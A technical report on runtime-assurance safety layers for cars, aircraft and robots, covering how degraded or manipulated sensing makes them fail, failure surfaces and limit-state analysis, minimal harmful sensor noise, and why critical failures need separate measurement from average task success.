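# Safety layers that freeze or gate AI actions when sensing degrades: where they fail and how they are stress-tested

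## How a safety layer works and how sensing degrades

A safety layer is a component between a machine's controller and the machine. It checks each action the controller proposes, then lets it pass, changes it, replaces it or stops the machine. Engineers use safety layers in aircraft, cars, robots and spacecraft, mostly where the controller is too complicated to prove safe beforehand. Other names for them include runtime assurance, safety filter and shield. To check an action, the layer needs information from sensors about the machine's current state, such as its position and speed. If the sensors become noisy, slow, blocked or misleading, the layer can stop a machine that was in no danger or allow an unsafe action.

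### One control cycle

A car is 30 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. A computer drives the car by repeating the same cycle of steps every tenth of a second.

A radar measures the distance to the wall, and wheel sensors measure the speed. An estimator combines these readings with earlier ones into a state estimate, the short list of numbers (here just distance and speed) that all the later steps use. The primary controller, often a neural network, is responsible for driving the car to its destination and uses the estimate to propose an action. The safety layer checks the proposal and sends its output to the motor and brakes. The car moves, and the next cycle starts with new measurements.

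Suppose the primary controller has failed to detect the wall and proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. The safety layer calculates that a tenth of a second later the car would be 27.99 metres from the wall, moving at 20.2 metres per second. Its braking distance, which is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, would be 25.5 metres. That leaves about two and a half metres to spare, so the layer allows the action. In the next cycle the primary controller proposes the same acceleration, but now the car would end up 25.96 metres from the wall and need 26.01 metres to stop. The layer rejects the action and brakes fully, and the car stops about two and a half metres from the wall.

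### Simplex and runtime assurance

The standard design for such a layer, the Simplex architecture, comes from factory software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose line manager refused to install a process improvement that had worked on a pilot line, because the last change to the control code had shut down the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. Simplex was meant to solve this problem by letting engineers run new software on a live plant with a trusted program ready to take over. To demonstrate it, the researchers balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole standing on its end, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control program while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control but could not make it worse.

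Simplex has a primary controller, a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module. The decision module monitors the machine's state and switches control to the backup when continuing with the primary controller could soon lead to a safety violation. The backup and the decision module together form the safety layer.

An example from outside control, sorting a list, shows why this makes an unverified component usable. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha described two sorting programs, one slow and proven correct, the other fast and unproven. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is therefore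 correct no matter what replaces the fast program, and Sha points out that the replacement could even be a person.

Control allows only a weaker check, because there may be no way to determine whether a given steering command is the right one. But the system can often check whether executing the command would leave the machine in a state from which the backup can recover. If it would, the system accepts the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years. While the new controller is flying the aircraft, it should stay within the states where the old one could keep the aircraft stable.

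*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of a safety layer. A runtime assurance mechanism takes the current state and the primary controller's desired action, and returns an action that must keep the machine safe and, as far as that allows, stay close to the desired one. The primary controller can be anything that issues commands, including a human. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses no model of the pilot, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

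A safety layer doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, which makes it attractive to people who want to use neural networks. Commercial aviation requires developers to address any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and attempts to prove properties of large learned controllers rigorously usually fail. With a safety layer, engineers prove a property of the layer instead. That proof gets no harder as the network grows, and they don't have to redo it after retraining. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) takes this approach and reports simulations of a microgrid, a small local power network, that stayed within its safety limits even under attacks on the neural controller's inputs. Hobbs and colleagues caution that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even though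 a safety layer raises confidence in the system.

Classic Simplex still requires a proven backup controller, and there is no direct recipe for making one for machines with nonlinear dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement for cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are computers that act on the physical world. The primary controller proposes one command, and the backup controller, which may be a neural network, extends that command into a plan. For a car, the plan might be to carry out the command, then steer to the roadside and stop. The decision module simulates the plan or, where disturbances such as wind matter, computes every state the plan could lead to. If all of those states are acceptable, the module stores the plan and executes its first command. If some are not, or if the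 computation runs out of time, the module continues with the previously stored plan.

The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe plan, and the decision module replaces that plan only with another that has passed the check, so the machine always has a safe plan. The proof would also hold for a module that rejected every new plan, but the machine could then do nothing useful. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the primary controller keeps control at every step: its commands must always leave a safe plan available, the backup must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept it. In one simulated test, two F-16s collided when neural networks flew the aircraft directly. With the checks in place, all 15 aircraft crossed the same circle and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The checks require considerably more computing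 in every cycle and an accurate model of the machine.

### The safe set

A safety test needs to do more than check that a system has not yet failed, because failure may already be unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not broken a rule yet but certainly will. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rules now from the safe set, the smaller collection of states from which some available sequence of actions avoids failure. For the car, the safe set contains every combination of distance and speed at which it has enough room to stop.

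The property that makes such a set useful is forward invariance. A set S is forward invariant, under a given way of controlling the machine, if

$$x(t_0) \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; x(t) \in S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0,$$

where x(t) is the state at time t. A machine that starts inside S stays inside it for good, and since no state in S is a failure, it never fails. Whether a set has this property depends on the controller and on the physics. On a wet road that halves the braking, the car at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop, and its position 30 metres from the wall, comfortably safe a moment ago, lies outside the safe set.

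Designers can compute the safe set in advance and check whether the current state is in it, but this is often infeasible for complicated machines. They can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state in every cycle and test whether it ends in a state known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that these forecasts can become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they run. Sets computed in advance are usually smaller than the true safe set, so the layer sometimes intervenes when the proposed action would have been safe. This report calls the frequency of these unnecessary interventions conservatism.

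### Pass, modify, switch or freeze

A safety layer should pass most actions unchanged. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". One pilot they consulted expected that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead pilots to turn the system off.

A layer that modifies actions looks for the safe action closest to the proposed one. It commonly uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In each cycle, the layer solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest action that keeps this quantity from falling too fast. The limit on how fast it can fall tightens towards the edge, so the car eases off the accelerator some distance from the edge and brakes progressively harder as it approaches.

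Simplex switches control entirely to the backup controller. This is simpler to verify than an optimisation, but near the edge of the safe set it can flip control back and forth, which wears out actuators and unsettles passengers. Designers can prevent this by latching the switch, so that the backup stays in charge until a release condition holds. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

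When a safety layer freezes, it stops issuing new actions and either holds the last command or brings the machine to a halt. For the car near the wall, holding the last command means continuing to accelerate, so halting is the right choice. Halting does not suit every machine, though. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a legged robot stopped in mid-stride may fall over. Black-Box Simplex repeats the last command of a stored plan indefinitely, so the plan passes the check only if that command is safe to repeat, such as keeping the brakes on in a parked car.

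Safety layers may also gate actions on a condition unrelated to the action itself. A typical gate passes commands only while the sensor data they are based on is recent enough.

### How sensing degrades

Everything after the measuring step works from the state estimate. Sensors can corrupt that estimate in several ways.

| Kind of degradation | Example | What reaches the safety layer |
|---|---|---|
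| Noise | A radar's distance readings scatter by half a metre from one cycle to the next | Values that are right on average and wrong each time |
| Bias | Worn tyres make a car's wheel sensors overstate its speed by 2 per cent | Values that are wrong in the same direction every time |
| Dropout | A loose cable cuts off a camera for several cycles | Nothing new |
| Stuck value | A jammed vane on an aircraft returns the same angle while the nose rises | A constant that was once correct |
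| Obscured view | A parked lorry hides a pedestrian from a laser scanner | An accurate picture with something missing |
| Delay | An image arrives 150 milliseconds after the camera took it | A correct description of the recent past |
| Manipulation | Someone broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals near a drone | Whatever position the attacker picked |

Even a modest sensing error can cause a crash, as in the wall example if the radar reads 3 metres too long. The numbers inside the computer are the same as before, so the layer allows the first acceleration and brakes at the second. But the car now has only 24.99 metres of road and needs 25.5 to stop. It hits the wall at almost 3 metres per second, even though the safety layer's arithmetic is correct. A perfect radar whose readings arrive 150 milliseconds late gives almost the same result, because at 20 metres per second the car covers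 3 metres in that time.

A system can detect some of these faults by inspecting the data. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for a missing "heartbeat", the regular signal each component sends to show it is running, and reasonableness checks that reject values outside a plausible range. A separate failure monitor can catch a dead or outdated sensor signal and keep the safety layer from acting on it. Without such a check, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground after a failure of the inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's motion and attitude. Its requirements therefore forbid an automatic recovery while a supporting subsystem has failed.

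Disengaging is sensible when a pilot is there to take over, but a driverless machine needs another response, such as switching to a backup that works without the failed sensor. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of Laine, Chiu and Tomlin's "Eyes-Closed Safety Kernel", which uses only inertial sensing when a robot's vision fails.

Dropouts are easy to catch this way, and so are delays if each reading carries a trustworthy timestamp. A stuck value can be detected eventually because real readings jitter. Plausible errors are harder to catch. A steady bias of a few per cent passes every range check, a scan of an empty street can look the same as a scan with a pedestrian behind a lorry, and a competent attacker will choose values that look ordinary. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about robots that handle objects, which may grasp the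 wrong cup without triggering a health alarm because every sensor is working.

In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) tested a standard barrier-function filter under plausible errors. They sent a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot past two obstacles using only its own odometry, which estimates position from leg movements and inertial sensors. The odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18 per cent, and the researchers added a constant sideways bias of 15 centimetres. External cameras recorded the robot's true position.

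In three of ten runs, the robot's centre crossed into the keep-out zone around an obstacle. In some runs, the bias put the estimated position on the opposite side of the first obstacle from the real robot, so the filter corrected too little. In others, the robot was much further along its path than estimated and ran into the second obstacle. Ten runs are too few to establish a failure rate, but the recorded tracks leave little doubt that errors in the position estimate caused the failures.

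### Three ways to model sensor error

A designer who wants to guarantee anything despite imperfect sensors has to state what errors can occur. Designers usually make one of three assumptions about these errors, and each supports a different guarantee.

If sensing errors are random with a known distribution, the safety layer's guarantee is probabilistic. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator, assumes such errors and returns an estimate with a measure of its likely spread. Learned vision systems rarely have a known error distribution, so *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calibrates on data instead. For each camera image, its method produces a set of possible states that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses. The layer allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set.

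In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) propose a method that keeps the true state out of danger with a chosen probability at each instant. They say they have not shown that this probability holds over a whole trip, which would be a stronger result. A machine that runs ten checks a second makes 600 in a minute, so a 1 per cent risk at each check does not by itself put any useful limit on the risk over the minute.

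The bounded model uses no probabilities and assumes only that the error never exceeds a stated size. If the radar is accurate to within 3 metres, a reading of 30 metres means the wall is between 27 and 33 metres away. That range is the uncertainty set, which contains every state that is possible given the measurement and the bound. A layer that keeps the car safe for every state in the set guarantees no collision as long as the bound holds. If the radar is ever off by 4 metres, the guarantee no longer applies, so it matters how the designer chose the bound. Rober and colleagues suggest using known properties of the estimator or formal verification tools. A designer who has neither has to make an informed guess.

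In the adversarial model, an attacker chooses the error to cause harm, usually within a limit on its size. The mathematics can be the same as in the bounded case, since a guarantee that covers every error in a set also covers an attacker who stays within that set. Guarantees that rely on randomness no longer hold. For example, averaging many readings cancels independent noise, but it doesn't help if an attacker pushes every reading in the same direction. The limit on the error must also be based on what an attacker can reach and alter, because the accuracy on a sensor's data sheet describes an undisturbed sensor. The effect of an attack also depends on which component it reaches. The microgrid simulations described earlier dealt with false inputs to the neural controller, and a safety layer is in a much worse position if it reads the same false values.

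### The measured state as the true state

Classic safety layers use none of these three models. They assume that the states of the plant are observable, meaning that its measurements are enough to determine them, as Sha and colleagues stated in 1995. The algorithms that Hobbs and colleagues present all begin with an input named "Current State". They handle uncertainty by adding a disturbance term to the equations of motion. This can account for a gust of wind or weak brakes, but the calculation still uses the measured distance uncorrected. In Black-Box Simplex, the primary controller, the backup and the decision module all receive the same state in each cycle, so an error in that state affects all three. Gao and colleagues warn of this shared dependence in robots, where one outdated estimate can affect both the planner and the filter meant to catch the planner's errors.

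Paudel and Borquez give two reasons why a filter designed for the true state can fail when it receives an estimate instead. The real machine may already be outside the safe set by the time the filter engages. The estimation error also keeps changing, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it a second later. The risk can grow quickly with the size of the error. Rober and colleagues simulated quadrotor flights with a constant bias in each run. With a standard filter, 0.1 per cent of runs became unsafe at a small error setting, and 17.7 per cent did when they tripled it.

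The classic safety filter guarantee applies to the measured state, so it holds for the real machine only as far as the measurement is accurate. Newer filters allow for sensor error, but how their guarantees combine with the uncertainties of a real perception system is still an open problem, according to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*.

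## What a failure surface is

A failure surface is the boundary between the combinations of conditions in which a system avoids a critical failure and those in which it doesn't. Every machine that relies on sensors can tolerate some error in them but crashes if there is enough. How much it can tolerate usually depends on several conditions at once. For example, a car that copes with late readings may crash if the readings are also wrong, or if it is going a little faster.

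To define one, a tester lists the conditions that a test can vary, such as the noise level, the delay, the bias, the size of an attack and the state in which the machine starts. One choice of values for all of them is a point x. (The machine's own state, which changes during the test, is written s below.) The tester also names the critical failure in advance and picks a margin g(x) that measures how far the machine stayed from it. For a car approaching a wall, the margin could be the gap left when the car stops, counted as negative if the car needed more road than it had. Then

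$$\text{failure set} = \{x : g(x) < 0\}, \qquad \text{failure surface} = \{x : g(x) = 0\}.$$

With two conditions, the failure surface is a curve, and with n conditions it normally has n − 1 dimensions. Some tests record only whether the system crashed. The surface still exists, but a single run doesn't show how close the system came to it. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (Vořechovský, 2022) deals with this case.

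A failure surface describes a whole system, including its sensors, estimator, primary controller, safety layer and brakes. Retraining the network or fitting different tyres can move the surface.

### Limit states in structural engineering

The idea comes from civil engineering. Designers of buildings and bridges used to rely on a factor of safety, the ratio of what a structure can carry to what it has to carry. According to Der Kiureghian's *Structural and System Reliability*, they at first set this ratio by judgement, without explicitly considering how much loads and strengths vary. From the 1920s to the 1950s, Max Mayer, Alfred Freudenthal and Alfred Pugsley developed the case for using probability and statistics instead.

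Structural engineers describe failure with a limit state function. For a beam, it can be as simple as g = R − S, where R is the strength and S is the load, and the beam breaks when g is negative. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Principles of limit state design* gives the general form, in which g depends on loads, material properties and dimensions, g = 0 is the limit state equation, and g < 0 identifies the adverse state.

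JCSS also separates ultimate limit states, such as rupture or overturning, from serviceability limit states, such as cracks or uncomfortable vibrations. Exceeding an ultimate limit state even once counts as failure. Designers may accept exceeding some serviceability limits a certain number of times or for a certain length of time. A safety layer's critical failures are like ultimate limit states, while its unnecessary interventions are closer to serviceability problems.

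In 1974 Hasofer and Lind published a measure of safety that depends only on where the failure surface lies. An earlier method could give different answers for the same structure depending on how the engineer wrote g, for example as R − S or as R/S − 1. Hasofer and Lind expressed every uncertain quantity in standard deviations from its mean and took the shortest distance from the mean to the failure surface. Engineers can convert that distance into an approximate probability of failure if the surface is nearly flat.

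Der Kiureghian expects these methods to work for any problem that fits the limit state form. In a machine with degraded sensing, noise, delay and bias take the place of the loads. But the margin g is usually harder to calculate than a beam's, because the controller acts on each bad reading and its action affects what the sensors measure next. Finding g for one set of conditions therefore generally takes a simulation or test of the whole episode.

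### A braking example

In a case simple enough to solve by hand, a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. Its safety layer brakes when the measured distance falls to 43.3 metres, which leaves a margin of 10 metres.

Suppose the range sensor reads b metres too long and the brakes come on t seconds late. When the sensor reads 43.3 metres, the wall is really 43.3 − b metres away. The car then covers another 20t metres before it starts to slow. The margin is therefore

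$$g(t, b) = (43.3 - b) - 20t - 33.3 = 10 - 20t - b.$$

The car collides when 20t + b exceeds 10, and the failure surface is the straight line 20t + b = 10.

| Delay | Range bias | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 m | Stops |
| 0.3 s | None | 4 m | Stops |
| None | 6 m | 4 m | Stops |
| 0.3 s | 6 m | −2 m | Hits the wall at about 5 m/s |

A tester who varies one fault at a time will correctly find that the car tolerates delays up to 0.5 seconds and biases up to 10 metres. But the car can still crash when both faults are within those limits, and tests of single faults cannot find crashes caused by a combination. The failure surface runs diagonally across the rectangle of permitted values, so exactly half of the combinations inside the rectangle end in a crash. If a third fault used up the margin in the same additive way, five sixths of the combinations would end in a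 crash.

Real faults do occur together. Fog, for example, shortens the range of a laser scanner (lidar) and reduces the contrast of a camera image at the same time. Yet existing work considers compound faults only marginally, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). One likely reason is the number of tests required. The paper's fault-injection toolkit has 94 routines for corrupting camera, lidar and radar data, each with four severity levels. Testing every routine at every level takes 376 runs, and testing every pair of routines at every combination of levels takes about 70,000.

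The starting state also matters. At 22 metres per second the same car needs 40.3 metres to stop. If the safety layer still brakes at 43.3 metres, a 10 per cent increase in speed uses up 7 of the 10 metres of margin before any sensor has gone wrong.

### Safe sets, operating conditions and accuracy curves

The failure surface is a boundary in the space of test conditions, which include the sensor's bias. It differs from the edge of the safe set, which is a boundary in the space of states (for this car, distances and speeds) and does not move when the sensor is biased.

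The two are connected because the starting state can be one of the test conditions. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) studied an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the images, and the critical failure is straying 10 metres from the centreline. The researchers assumed the worst possible sequence of errors up to a bound, which they set to cover a given share of the network's errors on test images.

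For any one bound on the errors, the calculation finds all the starting states from which the aircraft could leave the runway within 20 seconds. Widening the bound enlarged this set of states. From one starting state on the centreline, the aircraft was provably safe with a bound covering 99.68 per cent of the observed errors and unsafe with one covering 99.7 per cent, so the failure surface lies between those values. With other settings of the steering controller, the aircraft remained safe at 99.7 per cent.

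The conditions in which a maker permits its system to run, such as dry roads in daylight, are often called the operational design domain. The maker chooses these conditions, but the failure surface is a property of the machine that somebody has to discover. Ideally, the permitted conditions lie well inside that surface. But the maker of the example car might test a delay of 0.3 seconds and a bias of 6 metres only separately, then permit every combination up to those limits, without knowing that the two together cause a crash.

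Accuracy curves come from benchmarks of perception software. Possenti and colleagues cite a benchmark that ran object detectors on data with 27 kinds of artificial corruption. Plotting accuracy against the severity of a corruption shows how quickly perception gets worse, but not when the car crashes, because the benchmark doesn't include driving or braking.

Detectors with the same accuracy can differ in whether their errors are dangerous. In one driving scenario analysed in *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), missed detections could cause a collision only if there were at least 19 of them within 150 frames. A detector that misses 10 per cent of frames at even intervals has 15 misses in any 150 frames and stays below this threshold. A detector that misses just as many frames overall, but in long bursts, may exceed it. The threshold also depends on which outcome counts as critical, and a collision of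 the most severe class required at least 35 misses.

Finding some failures is also easier than locating the failure surface. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes FADE, a testing tool that injected camera and lidar faults into Apollo, an industrial driving system, and found safety violations. The paper leaves for future work the question of how robust the system is to changes in the faults' parameters.

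### Random outcomes

In the braking example, the same delay and bias always give the same result. In practice, two runs with the same delay and bias may end differently, because the noise, the road surface or the behaviour of other drivers varies. Each point x then has a probability of failure, p(x), and testers replace the failure surface with a contour where p(x) equals a chosen value.

Suppose the point at which the example car starts to brake also varies at random, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The probability of a crash is then

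$$p(t, b) = \Phi(20t + b - 10),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the old failure surface, the car now crashes half the time. The 1 per cent contour lies at 20t + b = 7.7, and the one-in-a-million contour at about 5.2. The 6-metre bias that was safe on its own now causes a crash in roughly one stop in 30,000. Whether it counts as safe depends on the contour, so a tester who reports a failure surface for a random system has to say which probability it represents.

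*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) derives probabilistic guarantees for neural networks that steer aircraft away from collisions. Such guarantees do not cover an attacker, and Lin and colleagues show how much this matters using a simulated rover that has to avoid obstacles. From each starting state, they ran 10,000 simulations with random errors in the position estimate. The results settled after about a tenth of the runs, which would normally reassure a tester, but they still missed many states from which a worst-case sequence of errors leads to a collision.

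### Irregular surfaces

With a straight failure surface like the car's, making a harmful fault worse never makes the car safe. Other surfaces can be non-monotonic. Suppose the car has a 6-metre bias and a timeout that stops it if its data are more than 0.4 seconds old. Delays up to 0.2 seconds are safe, and delays between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds cause a crash. Longer delays are safe again because the timeout stops the car well before the wall. A tester who tried only a one-second delay, expecting it to be the hardest case, would miss the crashes at shorter delays.

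The surface may also have disconnected pieces. If the range sensor reads far too short, the car brakes long before the wall, and a lorry may hit it from behind. A tester who also counts this as a critical failure has two failure regions, with normal operation between them. JCSS likewise requires several limit state equations for a structure with several failure modes. The tester can combine the equations by taking the smallest margin, but the combined surface usually has corners. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) handles only a single limit state function and leaves systems with several to future work.

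Irregular shapes cause trouble for standard numerical methods, many of which look for the surface by following the margin downhill. Vořechovský points out that these searches can get stuck in a local minimum, and that they fail where the margin jumps or takes only two values. Engineers now study structures with so many variables that nobody can picture the limit states. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) suggests investigating the shape of the failure region instead of concentrating on its probability.

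### The smallest harmful noise

Even without the whole surface, it helps to know the distance to its nearest point, since any smaller disturbance is harmless. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, compute this distance for neural networks that choose from a fixed list of commands. In their model, the machine moves from one state to the next according to

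$$s_{i+1} = h\big(s_i,\, a(s_i + \delta_i)\big), \qquad \Delta = \max_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty.$$

Here δᵢ is the sensor error at step i, a is the command the network outputs for the erroneous state, and h is a simulator that executes that command. Each error is expressed as a fraction of the sensor's full range. Δ is the largest error in any sensor at any step. The aim is to find the path to a critical failure that has the smallest Δ.

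The algorithm builds a tree of what the machine could do, with one branch from each state for every command. The command the network would give anyway requires no sensor error. For each of the others, a verification program finds, to within 0.01 per cent of the sensor's range, the smallest error that would make the network give it. The algorithm extends the tree along the unexplored branch that requires the least error, and it stops when it reaches a critical failure. It reports the largest error on that path as the smallest error level that can lead to a critical failure.

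The proof is by contradiction. If another path led to failure with less noise, each of its branches would need less than the supposed answer. The algorithm would have explored all of them first and stopped there. Stopping the search early still proves that any noise below the level reached so far is harmless. The search can also run backwards in time, from a collision to a safe starting state.

Krish and colleagues tested four simulated systems.

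| System | Task | Critical failure | Smallest harmful noise found, as a share of sensor range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Steer an unmanned aircraft clear of another | Coming within 500 feet | 0.63% |
| Dubins Rejoin | Fly in formation with a lead aircraft | Coming within 150 feet | 7.2% |
| Cart Pole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | Tilting over 12 degrees or leaving the track | 1.6% |
| Lunar Lander | Land on a pad | Missing the pad or drifting too far sideways | 0.1% |

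For ACAS Xu, the limit is about 385 feet of distance and just over two degrees in each angle. Tests with noise in only some of its sensors show the same joint effect as the braking example. To cause a collision, errors in distance alone had to exceed 10 per cent of the range, while errors in the other aircraft's heading alone had to reach 2.25 per cent and errors in its bearing alone 1.38 per cent. With errors in both bearing and heading, the limit was about 0.85 per cent. Adding distance errors lowered it to 0.63 per cent, even though distance looks almost irrelevant when tested alone.

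The duration of the errors also mattered. No single bad reading caused a failure in any experiment, and most failures in ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin flights required errors in over three quarters of the steps.

A provable minimum can also be used to check other tests. On Cart Pole, Krish and colleagues compared their minimum with the results of three published attack methods over 50 trials. The best method first succeeded at 1.65 per cent noise, close to the true minimum of 1.6, and succeeded every time at 2.5 per cent. The other two had no success below 13.2 and 14.7 per cent. A tester relying on either would have placed the failure surface at least eight times too far out.

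The proof covers one starting state at a time. To find the most vulnerable starting state for ACAS Xu, the researchers used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth model to the results to choose the next trial. It got close to the minimum in about 110 trials, while random sampling took more than 200. But it did not consistently find the exact minimum, which lies among abrupt jumps in the results, and the starting state it returned needed 0.65 per cent.

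The method does not scale far. Cart Pole has two commands, so a run of 15 steps has at most 32,768 paths. Dubins Rejoin has 16 commands, so a run of the same length can have more than 10¹⁸. The algorithm skips most paths, but Krish and colleagues acknowledge that it works only when the number of paths is not too large. They therefore capped the length of the Cart Pole and Lunar Lander runs. The guarantee does not cover longer runs, which might fail with less noise.

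Results for a fixed list of commands may not carry over to a controller that can give any command in a range, as most steering and braking controllers do. When the researchers replayed their Dubins Rejoin noise on the original continuous controller, the aircraft came closer together but never collided. Lin and colleagues' method can handle continuous commands, but it computes its answer on a grid of states. The taxiing aircraft, with three state variables, needed about a million grid points, and the rover, with time as a fourth variable, needed 100 million. Each further variable multiplies the number of points by about a hundred, so for most full-sized vehicles, testers have to search for failures by simulation.

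## Preventing critical failures versus improving the average

A failure surface covers only critical failures, not how well the machine otherwise does its job. Most evaluations of learned controllers report an average, such as the share of tasks completed. Engineers should judge a safety layer by the critical failures that still happen when sensing is degraded if three premises are true: some outcomes, such as a fatal collision, cannot be undone; these outcomes are too rare to change an average much; and a safety layer matters mainly in rare conditions, so an average over ordinary runs is a poor measure of it.

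### Two layers compared

Suppose a company tests two safety layers on the same vehicle, with 100,000 runs each.

| | Completed | Stopped | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 99,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Layer B | 95,000 | 4,998 | 2 |

Layer A has the better completion rate, 99 per cent against 95. Collisions hardly affect this comparison, because completing the 20 runs in which A collided would have raised its rate only to 99.02 per cent.

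The two layers can be compared by counting a stop as 1 unit of harm and a collision as C units. Layer A's total is then 980 + 20C and layer B's is 4,998 + 2C, so B is better when C is above about 223. A delivery robot bumping into a kerb may well be less bad than 223 stops, but a car hitting a pedestrian is far worse.

### Do the premises hold?

Irreversible outcomes matter because they affect all later runs. After a stop, the vehicle can usually restart and finish its trip, but after a bad enough collision it makes no more trips. Over 10,000 runs, a vehicle has about a 14 per cent chance of avoiding any collision under layer A and an 82 per cent chance under layer B. The difference between reversible and irreversible outcomes is a matter of degree, though, since a garage can repair a dented bumper and a stop on a motorway can be fatal.

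The second premise is true of many well-trained controllers. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that DeepMind trained to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes, so its average score was practically that of a humanoid that never falls. Some averages even count an episode with a collision as a success. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that have to act in real time, therefore reports a safe success rate alongside the success rate. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its destination. The safe success rate counts only those without a collision, contact with a hazard or traffic violation on the way.

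When a machine crashes often, its critical failures show up in its average performance. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, simulated a learned controller at a road junction. With five vehicles and no safety layer, it had collisions in 15 of 100 test cases.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the layer. In theory, a layer can be what Gao and colleagues call minimally restrictive, accepting every command inside the safe set and intervening only at the boundary. Most runs would then go the same way without the layer, so the completion rate would mainly measure the primary controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the primary controller affects how often a certified backup takes over and how often the task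 succeeds, but not the limit on the probability of a safety violation.

Real layers intervene more often than the ideal one, so the average contains some information about them, mostly about their stops. In the example, the four-point gap in completion comes entirely from B's extra stops.

Testing under degraded conditions can also change which parts of a layer look useful. *Dual Stress* (2026) re-tested a collision monitor for navigating robots in eleven conditions chosen in advance, without readjusting its alarm thresholds. Five conditions degraded its sensing: delays of 50 and 100 milliseconds, noise, a 5 per cent chance of losing each measurement, and a combination of the longer delay, noise and losses. The monitor's two warning signals were largely redundant in most conditions. But under the two heaviest sensor corruptions, the first signal caught a smaller share of the collisions that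 braking could prevent, and the second caught many that the first missed. An engineer who tested only with good sensors might have removed the second signal. The researchers had not yet run a control in which the robot brakes when there is no alarm, so it is unclear how many collisions were avoided because of the monitor's timing.

### Is a correct expected cost enough?

An advocate of expected cost can accept all three premises and still see no need for a special rule about critical failures. On this view, completion rate is the wrong average, and an average cost that includes C counts collisions properly. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that decides one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By expected value alone, this company should not deploy a car that crashes more than once in 100 million miles. Aviation already uses this approach in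 ACAS X, a collision avoidance system which minimises an expected cost that is large for a collision and small for an alert (Katz et al., 2025).

This objection holds if C and the probabilities are correct, but usually neither is known well. Katz and colleagues note that the weights in ACAS X need careful tuning. In a simulated robot task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a controller trained with a penalty of 1 far exceeded its limits, and one trained with a penalty of 5 never learned to earn any reward. Choosing between two finished layers is easier, because it only requires knowing whether C is above or below 223.

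The figure of 223 is uncertain because it relies on 20 collisions in one test and two in the other. If the true rates are at opposite ends of their 95 per cent confidence intervals, the break-even value of C could be as low as about 130 or as high as about 800. The break-even value also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose all the collisions happened in fog, and fog is five times as common on the roads as it was in the test. Layer A would then have 100 collisions and B would have 10. If the number of stops stayed the same, B would be better for any C above about 45. Reporting the collision rate in fog separately avoids this problem, because readers can then adjust for how common fog is on their own roads.

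### The parked car

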